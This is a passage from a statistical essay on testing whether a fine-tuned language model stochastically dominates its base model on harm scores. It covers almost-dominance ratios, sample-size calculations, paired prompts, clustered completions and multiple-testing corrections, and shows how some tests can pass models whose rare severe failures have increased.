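A better statistic would not solve the problem. Berger proved in 1988 that when one sample is compared with a known distribution, no valid test of non-dominance has more power than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random 5% of the time. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues note in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) that the result extends easily to two samples. They explain that it holds because tiny changes in the tails can create or destroy dominance.

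No valid test can reliably detect dominance, because a change too rare to show up in the sample can remove it. Suppose a fine-tuned model dominates its base model. If we move one in a million of its outputs to the very bottom of the scale, where the base model scores even more rarely, it no longer dominates. A valid test can therefore find dominance for the altered model at most 5% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 outputs has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a moved output, and without one it looks exactly like a sample from the original model. So the test finds dominance for the original model at most about 5.1% of the time. Moving smaller and smaller fractions brings this limit down to 5%.

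The same problem arises for second-order dominance at the bottom of the scale. In a follow-up to Davidson and Duclos, Davidson gives the corresponding t statistic, which divides the difference in average shortfall by its standard error. Let y be the worst base output's score and t a threshold between y and the next-lowest score in either sample. Only the worst output falls short of t, by t − y. The base sample's average shortfall is therefore (t − y)/N, and the standard error is (t − y)√[(N − 1)/N³]. The t − y cancels, which leaves √[N/(N − 1)] again, so near the bottom of the scale one disastrous output is no stronger evidence than one slightly bad output.

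The second-order test does not have this problem at the top of the scale. Comparing the areas up to the highest score amounts to comparing the two means, and the t statistic for their difference can be as large as necessary with enough data.

### Restricting the range

One option is to claim dominance over only part of the scale. Restricted dominance requires F₁(t) ≤ F₀(t) for every threshold t from a lower limit a to an upper limit b. It holds exactly when the fine-tuned model is at least as good as the base model, on average, for every evaluator who prefers higher scores within that range and treats all scores at or below a as equally bad and all scores above b as equally good. The comparison still includes the share of outputs that score at or below a, but ignores how far below a they score.

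The researcher can fix the range in advance, based on what matters. Davidson and Duclos draw their justification from poverty research. On one view, everyone below a survival income is in desperate need, so what matters is how many such people there are, not exactly how little each has. A developer could similarly decide that any output below a certain score is unacceptable and count only how many outputs fall below it.

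Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call the choice of interval somewhat arbitrary, which is a good reason to make it before seeing the results. When Davidson and Duclos compared household incomes in several countries, they chose $1,500 as a reasonable lower limit, and remarked that it was also the point where they could begin to rank the United Kingdom and the United States. That may be a coincidence, but a developer who chooses the limit after seeing the scores could leave out the range where the fine-tuned model is worse.

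Alternatively, the researcher can report the widest range over which the data support dominance. With the upper limit fixed, this means finding the smallest lower limit at which the test still rejects non-dominance. Davidson and Duclos compare this limit to the end of a confidence interval, because it moves towards the bottom of the scale as the sample grows. In their income data, the bootstrap test at the 5% level established that the United Kingdom dominated the United States from $1,550 to $5,680. At the 10% level, the range was $1,068 to $5,784. Even with nearly 75,000 households, neither range reached the lowest incomes.

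Searching for the lower limit does not raise the error rate as long as the upper limit stays fixed. The claim is wrong only if the reported range includes a threshold where dominance fails. In that case, the range must include the highest such threshold, where the statistic exceeds 1.645 at most about 5% of the time.

The earlier derivation also shows how low the range can start. If k base outputs and no fine-tuned outputs are at or below the lower limit, the statistic there is √[kN/(N − k)], which is close to √k when k is small. It exceeds 1.645 only if k is at least 3, so the range cannot start below the third-worst base output. Three is still too few, because the normal approximation behind the critical value is poor for such small counts. If low outputs were equally likely to come from either model, all three would come from the base model with probability 1/8. With five, the probability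 is 1/32, which is below 5%, so for 2,000 base outputs the range should start no lower than the worst 0.25%.

### Rubrics with a few levels

Scoring outputs on a rubric avoids the obstacle without leaving out any levels. With four levels, dominance consists of three inequalities, the first of which compares the shares of outputs at the worst level. Reversing that inequality would require moving a definite fraction of the outputs, and the change would show up in a large enough sample, so Berger's result does not apply.

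In the following invented example, each model produces 2,000 outputs in response to its own random set of prompts.

| Outputs at or below this level | Base model | Fine-tuned model | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity (worst) | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.3 |
| Medium severity | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.2 |
| Low severity | 20.0% | 15.0% | 4.2 |

All three statistics are above 1.645, so the data establish first-order dominance at the 5% level. The smallest statistic is for the worst level, where the base model has 20 outputs and the fine-tuned model has 8. An exact calculation supports the result at this level. If worst-level outputs were equally likely to come from either model, the fine-tuned model would have 8 or fewer of the 28 about 1.8% of the time.

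Suppose the worst-level rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.04%, with the other two rows unchanged. Fine-tuning still removes 60% of the worst outputs, but the t statistic at that level falls to about 0.7, so the data no longer establish dominance. In samples of 2,000 outputs per model, the base model would produce 2 worst-level outputs on average and the fine-tuned model 0.8. Counts of 2 and 1 give a t statistic of about 0.6, and even counts of 2 and 0 give only 1.4.

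Switching to second-order dominance would not help, because on a rubric its first inequality also compares the shares of outputs at the worst level.

Giving both models the same prompts may help. Davidson's follow-up covers such paired samples by subtracting twice the covariance from the variance in the t statistic. At first order, only the prompts where the two models fall on different sides of the threshold count as evidence. Let u be the number of prompts where only the base model's output is at the worst level, and v the number where only the fine-tuned model's is. The statistic for N prompts is then

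T = (u − v) / √[u + v − (u − v)²/N].

Suppose five of the 2,000 prompts produce a worst-level output from both models. Subtracting these from the counts of 20 and 8 leaves u = 15 and v = 3, and the statistic rises from 2.3 to 2.8. Pairing has little effect on the statistic for rarer failures, because there are so few of them to pair.

These tests assume that the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. A developer who keeps adding outputs and checking the result will find dominance by chance more than 5% of the time. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for rubrics that allows continuous checking. At each threshold, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each pair of outputs, the bettor stakes a fraction of that wealth on the fine-tuned model's output scoring above the threshold when the base model's does not. The bettor wins the amount of the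 stake if this happens and loses it if the reverse happens. Otherwise the wealth does not change.

If dominance fails at some threshold, the bets there are unfavourable, so the bettor's wealth at that threshold has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore stop and declare dominance at the 5% level as soon as the wealth has reached 20 at every threshold. With worst-level rates of 1% and 0.4% and the best possible stake, the wealth at the worst level would typically reach 20 after about 2,200 pairs, close to the sample size in the example. In practice the researcher has to estimate the best stake from the data, so the test takes longer.

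For continuous scores, Arnold and colleagues also have to restrict the range. They draw a confidence band around each model's CDF that remains valid however often the researcher checks it, and declare restricted dominance when the two bands no longer overlap anywhere in the range. This can work only if the true CDFs differ by at least some minimum amount throughout the range.

Adding levels to a rubric gradually brings the original obstacle back, because each level, including the worst, then contains fewer outputs. Davidson and Duclos note that in the limit it again becomes impossible to reject non-dominance. A developer who wants to establish dominance therefore has to group the worst outputs together, either in the bottom level of a rubric or below the lower limit of a restricted range.

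### What grouping the worst outputs hides

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it is often mainly about outputs that the rubric puts at the same level. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are at the worst level, and all of them are graphic insults. After fine-tuning, only 0.4% are at that level, but all of them are usable instructions for a serious attack. The fine-tuned model can dominate on the rubric, but anyone who considers the instructions more than 2.5 times as bad as the insults may reasonably prefer the base model.

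Davidson and Duclos acknowledge that ignoring differences among the worst-off is "possibly controversial" ethically, but consider it statistically unavoidable. The ethical defence is weaker for language models than for poverty. It may be reasonable to treat everyone with an income below subsistence as equally desperate, but harmful outputs can differ enormously in the damage they do.

The statistical point is hard to dispute, but it applies only to what a researcher can infer from the scores. In the rubric example, the two models produced just 28 worst-level outputs between them, which a person could read in an afternoon. Reading them would reveal a change from insults to attack instructions, but not a kind of failure absent from both samples. The developer could also use prompts designed to provoke failures. This would produce more bad outputs to compare, but any dominance claim would then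 be about those prompts, not the ones users normally send.

Almost dominance takes a different approach to the problem. It keeps the whole scale in the comparison and allows a limited amount of violation.

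## What does almost dominance certify?

Machine-learning researchers who use stochastic dominance to compare models often test for almost dominance, which allows the better model to be worse in places, as long as these violations are small compared with the overall difference. The idea comes from *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002), which objects that strict dominance cannot rank some choices that almost everyone would find easy. In its example, one prospect pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays one dollar for certain. Neither dominates the other, because almost everyone would choose the first, but a person who places no value on money beyond one dollar would choose the second. Leshno and Levy call that person's preference extreme, doubt that anyone has it, and exclude it.

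### Which evaluators no longer count

Let V be the area between the two CDFs where the fine-tuned model's is higher (the violation), and G the area where it is lower (the gain). Almost first-order dominance requires

V / (V + G) ≤ ε,

where ε is a threshold below 0.5. In the million-dollar example the ratio is about one in a hundred million.

The threshold determines which evaluators have to agree. If u′(t) is the value that an evaluator puts on one more point at score t, the evaluator's gain from fine-tuning is

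∫ u′(t) [F₀(t) − F₁(t)] dt.

Each unit of V lowers the evaluator's expected utility by at most the highest value of u′, and each unit of G raises it by at least the lowest. The evaluator therefore prefers the fine-tuned model, or is indifferent, whenever the highest value is no more than G/V times the lowest. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives the theorem that almost first-order dominance holds if and only if every evaluator whose u′ varies by a factor of at most 1/ε − 1 prefers the fine-tuned model or is indifferent. That factor is 11.5 for a threshold of 0.08, 3 for 0.25 and 1.5 for 0.4. At 0.5 it is 1, which leaves only evaluators who value every point equally, so the claim becomes a comparison of averages.

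This exclusion matters little for investors, but on a harm scale it removes some reasonable people. An evaluator may care whether an output contains usable attack instructions and hardly at all about how polite the other outputs are. Leshno and Levy dismiss this kind of preference, which is steep at the bottom of the scale and flat above it. They accept that the choice of ε is subjective and suggest setting it by experiment, raising the best payoff of a prospect until 95% of subjects choose it.

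The original theorem for almost second-order dominance was wrong. Tzeng and colleagues give a counterexample and repair the definition by comparing average shortfalls instead of CDFs. The repaired version limits how unevenly an evaluator's marginal utility u′ may fall as the score rises. This excludes every evaluator who cares only about the average shortfall below some score t, because that evaluator's u′ drops to zero all at once at t. Strict second-order dominance holds exactly when all of these evaluators agree that one model is at least as good as the other. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes another variant that can exclude extremely risk-averse preferences, which makes it poorly suited to work on rare harms.

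### The violation ratio and its test

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a different ratio, which del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) define in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*. It squares the gaps between the quantile functions:

ε = ∫ [Q₀(p) − Q₁(p)]₊² dp / ∫ [Q₁(p) − Q₀(p)]² dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the numerator includes only the percentiles where the fine-tuned model is worse. The ratio is 0 if the fine-tuned model dominates and 1 if the base model does, and the ratios in the two directions add up to 1.

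Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A gap of 0.8 counts 64 times as much as a gap of 0.1, instead of 8 times, which helps with rare severe failures. But the theorem about evaluators no longer applies, and a model can have a low ratio even if its average score has fallen. Suppose the base model scores 1 on every output, and the fine-tuned model scores 0.8 on 90% of outputs and 2 on the rest. The ratio is about 0.26, which is below a threshold of 0.4, even though the average has dropped from 1 to 0.92.

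Squaring also causes trouble when a developer fine-tunes repeatedly. In *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, Müller and Wiesel (2026) construct three distributions in which each step lowers the worst 1% of scores by one point and raises a new 10% by one point. Each step has a ratio of 1/11, so the second distribution almost dominates the first at a threshold of 0.1, and the third almost dominates the second. But from the first to the third, the worst 1% fall by two points. The squared loss is four times as large while the squared gains only double, so the ratio rises to 1/6, above the threshold. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could pass every time and still fail against the original base model. Leshno and Levy's unsquared ratio does not have this problem.

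To test the ratio, del Barrio and colleagues prove a central limit theorem. For independent samples of n and m outputs, the error in the sample ratio ε̂, multiplied by √(mn/(m + n)), approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. The researcher estimates its standard deviation σ, for example with the bootstrap. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio is at least ε₀, and the test rejects it at the 5% level if

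ε̂ + 1.645 σ̂ √((m + n)/(mn)) < ε₀.

The left-hand side is also a 95% upper confidence bound on the true ratio, so a researcher can report the bound instead of only a pass or fail.

Del Barrio and colleagues tried the test on simulated normal distributions with 1,000 scores in each sample. With a true ratio of 0.01, the test showed that the ratio was below 0.05 about 93% of the time when one distribution was 1.5 times as spread out as the other, but only about 10% of the time when the spreads differed by 10%. A lightly fine-tuned model and its base are probably more like the second case. When the true ratio was exactly 0.05, the test wrongly reported a lower one in 9–10% of samples for the two more spread-out distributions, instead of the intended 5%.

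### Comparing neural networks

*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) brought the test into language research to compare neural networks trained with different random seeds and settings. Each score was one trained network's result on a test set, so the distributions described training runs, not individual outputs. Under the paper's rule, one type of network counts as better if the upper bound on its ratio is below 0.5. This rule produced a winner in all 510 comparisons taken from earlier research. A rule that required both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation produced one in 49% of the comparisons, and a test of strict dominance did so in about 1%.

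Dror and colleagues treat this as evidence of the test's power, but a threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet. By the formula above, the upper bounds in the two directions add up to more than 1, because each includes a margin of error, so a close comparison can end without a winner. Dror and colleagues instead write that the bounds add up to 1, which would guarantee a winner in almost every comparison.

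Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), whose software package *deep-significance* includes the test, recommend a stricter threshold of 0.2. In their simulations, the test produced no more false positives than standard methods such as the t test, but it missed more real differences. They measured false positives by drawing both samples from the same distribution, which is a fairly easy case because the sample ratio is then as likely to be above 0.5 as below it. False positives are more likely when the true ratio is right at the threshold, as in the simulations by del Barrio and colleagues.

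### The second-order version

Nitsure and colleagues extend the method to second-order dominance, which is more sensitive to low scores. They replace each quantile function with its integral from 0 to p. If I₁(p) and I₀(p) are these integrals for the fine-tuned and base models, the ratio is

ε₂ = ∫ [I₀(p) − I₁(p)]₊² dp / ∫ [I₁(p) − I₀(p)]² dp.

They prove a central limit theorem of the same form, so the rejection rule changes only in its σ. For two models that answer the same prompts, they give a variance that accounts for the dependence between the scores. They estimate the variance with the bootstrap, and prove that this works for a version of the statistic based on CDFs, but leave the proof for the quantile version to future work.

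The theorem requires bounded scores with a smooth density f such that f′/f³ is also bounded. Since f′/f³ is −½ times the derivative of 1/f², bounding it keeps 1/f² finite, so the density cannot fall to zero anywhere in the range. A score distribution whose density falls to zero towards the worst outputs therefore does not meet the condition.

Rubric scores have no density, and they also violate the assumption in del Barrio and colleagues' first-order theorem that scores fill a bounded interval without gaps. Nitsure and colleagues treated whole-number scores from ChatGPT's judgements as continuous and smoothed them with a normal curve. Smoothing hides the steps, but the theorem still does not cover the original scores. On a rubric, the ratio depends only on the shares of scores at a few levels, and a normal approximation may still be reasonable if the two CDFs clearly differ at every level.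 The approximation breaks down where the CDFs are equal or nearly equal, which is likely at the worst level if both models rarely score that low.

Nitsure and colleagues also show that a small second-order ratio limits how far fine-tuning can have lowered the mean score minus a risk measure called the Gini tail. This difference equals the average of the lower of two randomly drawn scores. It gives low scores more weight than the mean does, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs barely affects it.

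### The relative test

A single threshold is awkward for ranking many models, so Nitsure and colleagues also propose a relative test without one. It ranks models by their average violation ratio against all the others, lowest first. With only a fine-tuned model and its base, each has one ratio and the two add up to 1, so the model with the ratio below 0.5 ranks first. They note in a footnote that the relative test then reduces to an almost-dominance test with a threshold of 0.5.

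This claim means only that the fine-tuned model is closer to dominating the base than the base is to dominating it. With Leshno and Levy's ratio, that would amount to the fine-tuned model having a higher average. With squared gaps, the claim does not guarantee a higher average, as the example with the lower average shows.

### A tenfold increase that passes

Suppose a classifier scores the harm in each output from 0 to 1. Of the base model's outputs, 99.99% score 0.2 and the other 0.01% score 1. After fine-tuning, the ordinary outputs score only 0.1, but the worst failures, which score 1, are ten times as frequent, at 0.1% of outputs.

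With scores equal to minus the harm, the quantile functions differ in two places. Over a fraction 0.0009 of the percentiles, the fine-tuned model's score is 0.8 lower. Over the top 0.999 it is 0.1 higher. The first-order violation ratio is therefore

(0.0009 × 0.8²) / (0.0009 × 0.8² + 0.999 × 0.1²) = 0.000576 / 0.010566 ≈ 0.055.

This is below 0.08, the strictest of the three thresholds Nitsure and colleagues use (the others are 0.25 and 0.4). The unsquared ratio is about 0.007.

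The second-order ratio is only about 0.0000004, even though it should be more sensitive to the worst outputs. Strict second-order dominance fails because the worst 0.1% of outputs have an average harm of 1 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.28 before, and the fine-tuned model's average remains worse for every fraction up to 0.82%. But the improvement on ordinary outputs accumulates in the integrals over the remaining 99%, and squaring then makes the early deficit negligible.

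The table shows how common the worst outputs could become before the fine-tuned model missed each threshold, with everything else unchanged. The base model's rate is 0.01%.

| Threshold | Highest passing rate, first-order ratio | Highest passing rate, second-order ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.15% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.40% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.53% | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 5.8% |

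At a threshold of 0.5, the first-order ratio tolerates a 155-fold increase in the worst failures, and the second-order ratio a 578-fold increase.

These figures use the true distributions, so larger samples would only make the fine-tuned model more certain to pass. Small samples add another problem. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the fine-tuned model has a 37% chance of containing no worst-case output. The sample ratio is then exactly zero, and so is every bootstrap ratio, because the bootstrap can only redraw outputs from the sample. The upper confidence bound would also be zero, which looks like proof of full dominance.

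Whether the fine-tuned model is worse depends on how bad the worst outputs are. For every additional output with a harm of 1, fine-tuning lowers the harm of 1,110 ordinary outputs from 0.2 to 0.1. That may be a good tradeoff if the worst outputs are only very rude, but most people would presumably reject it if they are working instructions for a serious attack.

The four-level rubric from the first section gives a similar result. Model C, which produced more high-severity outputs than the base model, has a first-order violation ratio of 0.056, while Model B, which produced fewer, has a ratio of 0.42. By this measure, Model C is much closer to dominating the base. The second-order ratio ranks the two models correctly, with zero for Model B and about 0.0002 for Model C, but Model C would still pass at any threshold in the table.

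### Setting some outputs aside

Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2014), in *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order*, measure violations by asking what fraction of each model's outputs a researcher would have to set aside for the rest to satisfy dominance. The most efficient way is to discard the fine-tuned model's worst outputs and the base model's best. They prove that the smallest sufficient fraction is

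π = maximum over t of [F₁(t) − F₀(t)],

or zero if dominance already holds. This is the true value of the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D estimates from a sample.

In the tenfold example π is 0.0009, so dominance holds once the researcher sets aside nine outputs in 10,000 from each model. π is easy to understand and depends only on how the outputs are ranked. Violation ratios also depend on the outputs' scores, which Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues identify as a weakness of Leshno and Levy's version. If the classifier's developers gave the worst outputs a harm score of 10 instead of 1, π would still be 0.0009, but the first-order violation ratio would rise from 0.055 to 0.90.

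The nine outputs set aside from the fine-tuned model are the new failures, which is a drawback for safety work. A small π is reassuring only if it is small compared with the failure rate that matters, and here π is nine times the base model's failure rate.

Dror and colleagues reject an equivalent relaxation for another reason. A model can satisfy it while being slightly worse at every threshold. The 2014 paper by Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues shows that if two normal distributions differ only by a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, setting aside about 4% of each is enough to reverse their order. A developer who tolerated a π of 5% would therefore accept a model that was worse than its base by a tenth of a standard deviation throughout.

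### The case for the relaxation

The strongest argument for almost dominance is that data can establish it, whereas no test can reliably establish strict dominance over a whole continuous scale, because moving one output in a million can break it. Müller and Wiesel prove that almost dominance, in Leshno and Levy's unsquared form, is much more stable. If fine-tuning has raised the average score by δ, a change that moves scores by an average distance of at most d raises V/G by at most d/δ. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving one output in a million moves scores by an average of at most 0.000001, so if fine-tuning has raised the average by 0.1, V/G rises by at most 0.00001.

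The same stability lets the tenfold increase pass. A measure that barely changes because of one output in a million cannot change much because of nine in 10,000 either, unless the scale makes those outputs far worse than the rest.

Almost dominance can also reveal deterioration that a comparison of averages misses. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions, in which a new training programme for athletes raises average performance by about a third of a standard deviation but makes results 1.5 times as variable. Performance is worse across the lowest 25% of percentiles. With a large enough sample, a developer who looked only at averages would see an improvement and approve the programme. The violation ratio is about 0.10, so the programme would fail at a threshold of 0.08. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection against widespread losses, but little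 against rare ones.

Finally, almost dominance measures how far the fine-tuned model falls short of dominance, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues argue that any statistical model is an approximation, so researchers should decide how large a deviation matters and test for that. For harm scores, the size of the violation is more useful than the ratio, because improving the ordinary outputs lowers the ratio without preventing any failures. If the fine-tuned model in the tenfold example had no harm in its ordinary outputs, the ratio would fall from 0.055 to 0.014, but the model would produce just as many of the worst outputs. The unsquared violation V would still be 0.00072, and dividing it by the gap of 0.8 gives 0.0009, the increase in the rate of the worst failures.

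## How many samples does a dominance test need?

The number of outputs a developer needs depends mainly on the narrowest gap between the two CDFs over the range of scores the claim covers. If that gap is two percentage points in the middle of the scale, the developer needs several thousand to several tens of thousands of outputs per model to establish dominance, depending on the method. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed. These figures apply where a fair share of outputs score below each threshold. The next section covers failures too rare to appear in the sample.

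### Bands around both CDFs

One way to establish dominance is to draw a band around each sample CDF, wide enough to contain the true CDF, and check that the two bands do not overlap. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published an inequality for such bands in 1956, and Massart found its best constant in 1990. In the form that Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, give, it states that for n independent outputs

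P( maximum over t of |F̂(t) − F(t)| > √[ln(2/α) / (2n)] ) ≤ α.

The inequality holds for every sample size and every score distribution, including rubric scores with many ties.

Only one side of each band matters for dominance, because the danger is that the fine-tuned model's true CDF is higher than it looks or the base model's is lower. The probability that a sample CDF is off by more than ε in one given direction, at any threshold, is at most exp(−2nε²) as long as that figure is no more than one half. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each model gives

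ε = √[ln 40 / (2n)].

With at least 95% confidence, the true gap at every threshold is then no smaller than the observed gap minus 2ε. If the observed gap is 0.02 at its narrowest point in the range, 2ε has to be below 0.02, so

n > ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 outputs per model.

An observed gap of 0.04 would take about 4,600 outputs per model, and a gap of 0.01 about 73,800.

The bands hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so the researcher can choose both ends of the range after seeing the data. The bands also give a lower limit on the improvement at each threshold, which is more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

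### The minimum-t test and a test of means

Bands are an expensive way to establish dominance alone. The minimum-t test checks each threshold separately at the ordinary critical value of 1.645, so it does not pay for simultaneous coverage. To detect a true gap at one threshold with 80% power, it takes about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [F₀(1 − F₀) + F₁(1 − F₁)] / (F₀ − F₁)²

outputs per model, where 0.842 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time.

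The table compares the methods over a range where the gap is 0.02 near the median and wider everywhere else. Each model is given a separate random set of prompts. The numbers in the second column are smaller because they are calculated as if the gap in the sample equals the true gap. If the true gap is 0.02, the sample gap will be smaller than that about half the time, so a developer planning an evaluation should use the last column.

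| Method | Outputs per model if the sample gap is 0.02 | Outputs per model for 80% power if the true gap is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-t test | 3,400 | 7,700 |
| Bands around both CDFs | 18,400 | 27,400 |

The difference is larger at low scores because the bands, like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov cutoff, are no narrower there. If fine-tuning cuts the share of outputs below some threshold from 1% to 0.5%, the minimum-t test needs about 3,700 outputs per model for 80% power at that threshold. The bands would need about 295,000 even if the sample showed exactly that improvement.

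The minimum-t test also has a weakness, because a single narrow gap between the CDFs can decide its result. Davidson and Duclos had this problem when comparing household incomes in the United States and the Netherlands. The American sample CDF was always lower, but the curves were close between about $4,800 and $10,000, so it was hard to establish dominance over ranges that extended into that interval, even with 49,600 American and 5,000 Dutch households. In their simulations, the bootstrap version of the test reached a given power with 64 observations for one pair of distributions, but needed between 256 and 512 for a pair with smaller gaps.

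Several equally narrow gaps require more samples than one, because the test has to pass at every threshold. With three such gaps on a rubric, a developer can guarantee 80% power overall by planning for 93.3% power at each. For gaps of 0.02 near the median, this raises the number of outputs from 7,700 to about 12,400.

A test of means needs far fewer outputs than a dominance test. Suppose the base model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fine-tuning raises every score by 0.02. Detecting the rise in the mean with 80% power takes about 2,600 outputs per model. Showing dominance at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 takes between 7,700 and 14,800, because the gap is only 0.02 at each threshold and noise at any one of them can keep the test from showing dominance. The difference in means adds up the gaps over all thresholds, so much of this noise averages out. A developer who sizes an evaluation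 to compare averages will usually have too few outputs to establish dominance.

### When second-order tests need fewer samples

When outputs are scored on a rubric, the minimum-t test never needs more outputs for second-order dominance than for first-order dominance. The difference in area up to a threshold is a weighted sum of the CDF gaps at the lower levels, and the standard error of a sum is at most the sum of the standard errors. So if every first-order t statistic is above 1.645, every second-order one is too.

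The saving can be large if fine-tuning mainly improves the low scores. Consider a Model D, compared with the base model from the four-level rubric example:

| Outputs at or below this level | Base | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| High severity (worst) | 4% | 2% |
| Medium severity | 10% | 7% |
| Low severity | 30% | 29% |

Model D dominates at first order, but by only one percentage point in the last row. Detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 25,700 outputs per model. The second-order test adds the advantage at the two worst levels to the small one in the last row, so about 2,000 outputs are enough.

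As before, the number of samples needed does not fall if the evidence is weakest at the worst level. This is probably usual in safety evaluations, where the worst outputs are also the rarest.

For a continuous score over a restricted range, the same argument works if the researcher raises every score below the lower limit to that limit. Otherwise, the second-order test also counts how far each output falls below the limit. A few very low scores can then make the average shortfall so noisy that the second-order test needs more outputs than the first-order test.

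### Giving both models the same prompts

The figures so far assume that the two models answer separate sets of prompts. If both answer the same prompts, the variance of the gap falls by twice the covariance between their results. Miller illustrates this for averages with two models whose scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5 and no sampling noise. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, although Miller reports a reduction of a third. Detecting a difference of 0.03 with 80% power therefore takes about 727 questions, not the 969 that Miller gives.

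Sampling noise reduces the benefit of pairing. Suppose that the chance of scoring below a threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. With one output from each model per prompt, the correlation between the outcomes is only 1/6, because sampling adds independent randomness to each outcome. Pairing then reduces the 7,700 outputs in the earlier example to about 6,400. Even if the two models had identical chances on every prompt, the number would fall only to about 5,200.

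Pairing also helps detect violations of dominance. Beare and Clarke simulated 500 matched pairs with correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the power of all three tests they compared rose with the correlation. When the violation covered the whole distribution and the correlation was 0.75, a test based on the area of the violation had a substantial advantage over one based on its largest value. The advantage was slight with independent samples.

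Pairing can raise the variance if fine-tuning improves responses to prompts the base model handled badly and worsens responses to those it handled well, because the two models' scores are then negatively correlated. A small pilot run can estimate the correlation before the developer runs the full evaluation.

Bands around the two CDFs remain valid with shared prompts, because the two error probabilities add up to 5% however the samples are related. But each band depends on only one model's outputs, so pairing does not make it narrower.

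### Several completions per prompt

Sampling more outputs from the prompts already collected is often easier than finding new prompts, but those outputs are not independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models' answers, uses a formula from survey sampling for the loss of information. With k outputs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between outputs to the same prompt, the variance is larger than for independent outputs by a factor of

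1 + ρ(k − 1).

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ten completions per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5, so 200,000 outputs give about as much information as 36,000 independent ones. The table shows how quickly the benefit of adding completions per prompt shrinks for 20,000 prompts.

| Completions per prompt | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
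| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 26,700 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 33,300 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 36,400 |
| No limit | No limit | 40,000 |

Going from one completion to ten adds 180,000 outputs but only as much information as 16,400 new prompts would.

The correlation can differ from one threshold to another, so no single design effect applies to the whole CDF. If nearly all the worst outputs come from a few prompts, the correlation is high at the bottom of the scale, and repeating the other prompts adds little evidence there.

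Extra completions help more in a paired comparison than in evaluating one model, because pairing cancels part of the variation between prompts and leaves sampling noise as a larger share of what remains. Another of Miller's examples has 198 questions, with each answer scored right or wrong. With the corrected variance, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points, which is equivalent to having about 3.6 times as many questions. For one model alone, ten answers per question would be equivalent to 2.5 times as many.

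In the example with 200,000 outputs, a bootstrap that resampled individual outputs instead of whole prompts would give standard errors about 2.3 times too small. The simultaneous bands also assume independent outputs, and replacing n with 36,000 in their formula is only approximate. Using one completion per prompt preserves the bands' coverage guarantee.

Related prompts cause the same problem. For Anthropic models, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages and 1.10 on another reading test. Safety evaluations that paraphrase or translate the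 same harmful requests may well have similar problems. If so, the test should redraw original requests, each with all its variants.

The test also needs a reasonably large number of groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for standard errors of this kind, and warns that with 11–20 groups a nominal 5% test can give false positives 8–12% of the time. Thousands of outputs from a dozen basic scenarios are therefore weak evidence for dominance.

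Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs less random, is a poor way to save samples. Miller gives an example in which removing the randomness triples the variance between questions, because the model now always gets right or always gets wrong the questions it used to get right some of the time. A dominance test would also apply only to outputs at the lower temperature, where some of the bad outputs that users occasionally see at the normal temperature might never appear.

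### Testing many scores or checkpoints

Developers often save many checkpoints, or versions of a model, during fine-tuning and score each one for several kinds of harm. Whether they need to correct for the number of tests depends on what they claim.

A claim that one checkpoint dominates the base model on every score needs no multiple-testing correction, for the same reason that the minimum-t test needs none for checking many thresholds. The test has less power, however, because its result depends on the score with the weakest evidence of dominance.

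A developer who tests ten checkpoints and reports whichever passes needs to correct for multiple testing. If none of them dominates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. Davidson and Duclos suggest using the most significant pair's result to decide whether any distribution in a set dominates another. For the same reason, this is too lenient without a correction.

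The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With ten checkpoints, each test uses 0.5%, and the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.576. In the earlier example with a true gap of 0.02, the minimum-t test would then need about 14,600 outputs per model instead of 7,700. The bands would need about 30,000 instead of 18,400 for an observed gap of 0.02. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result at 0.05/10, the next at 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant.

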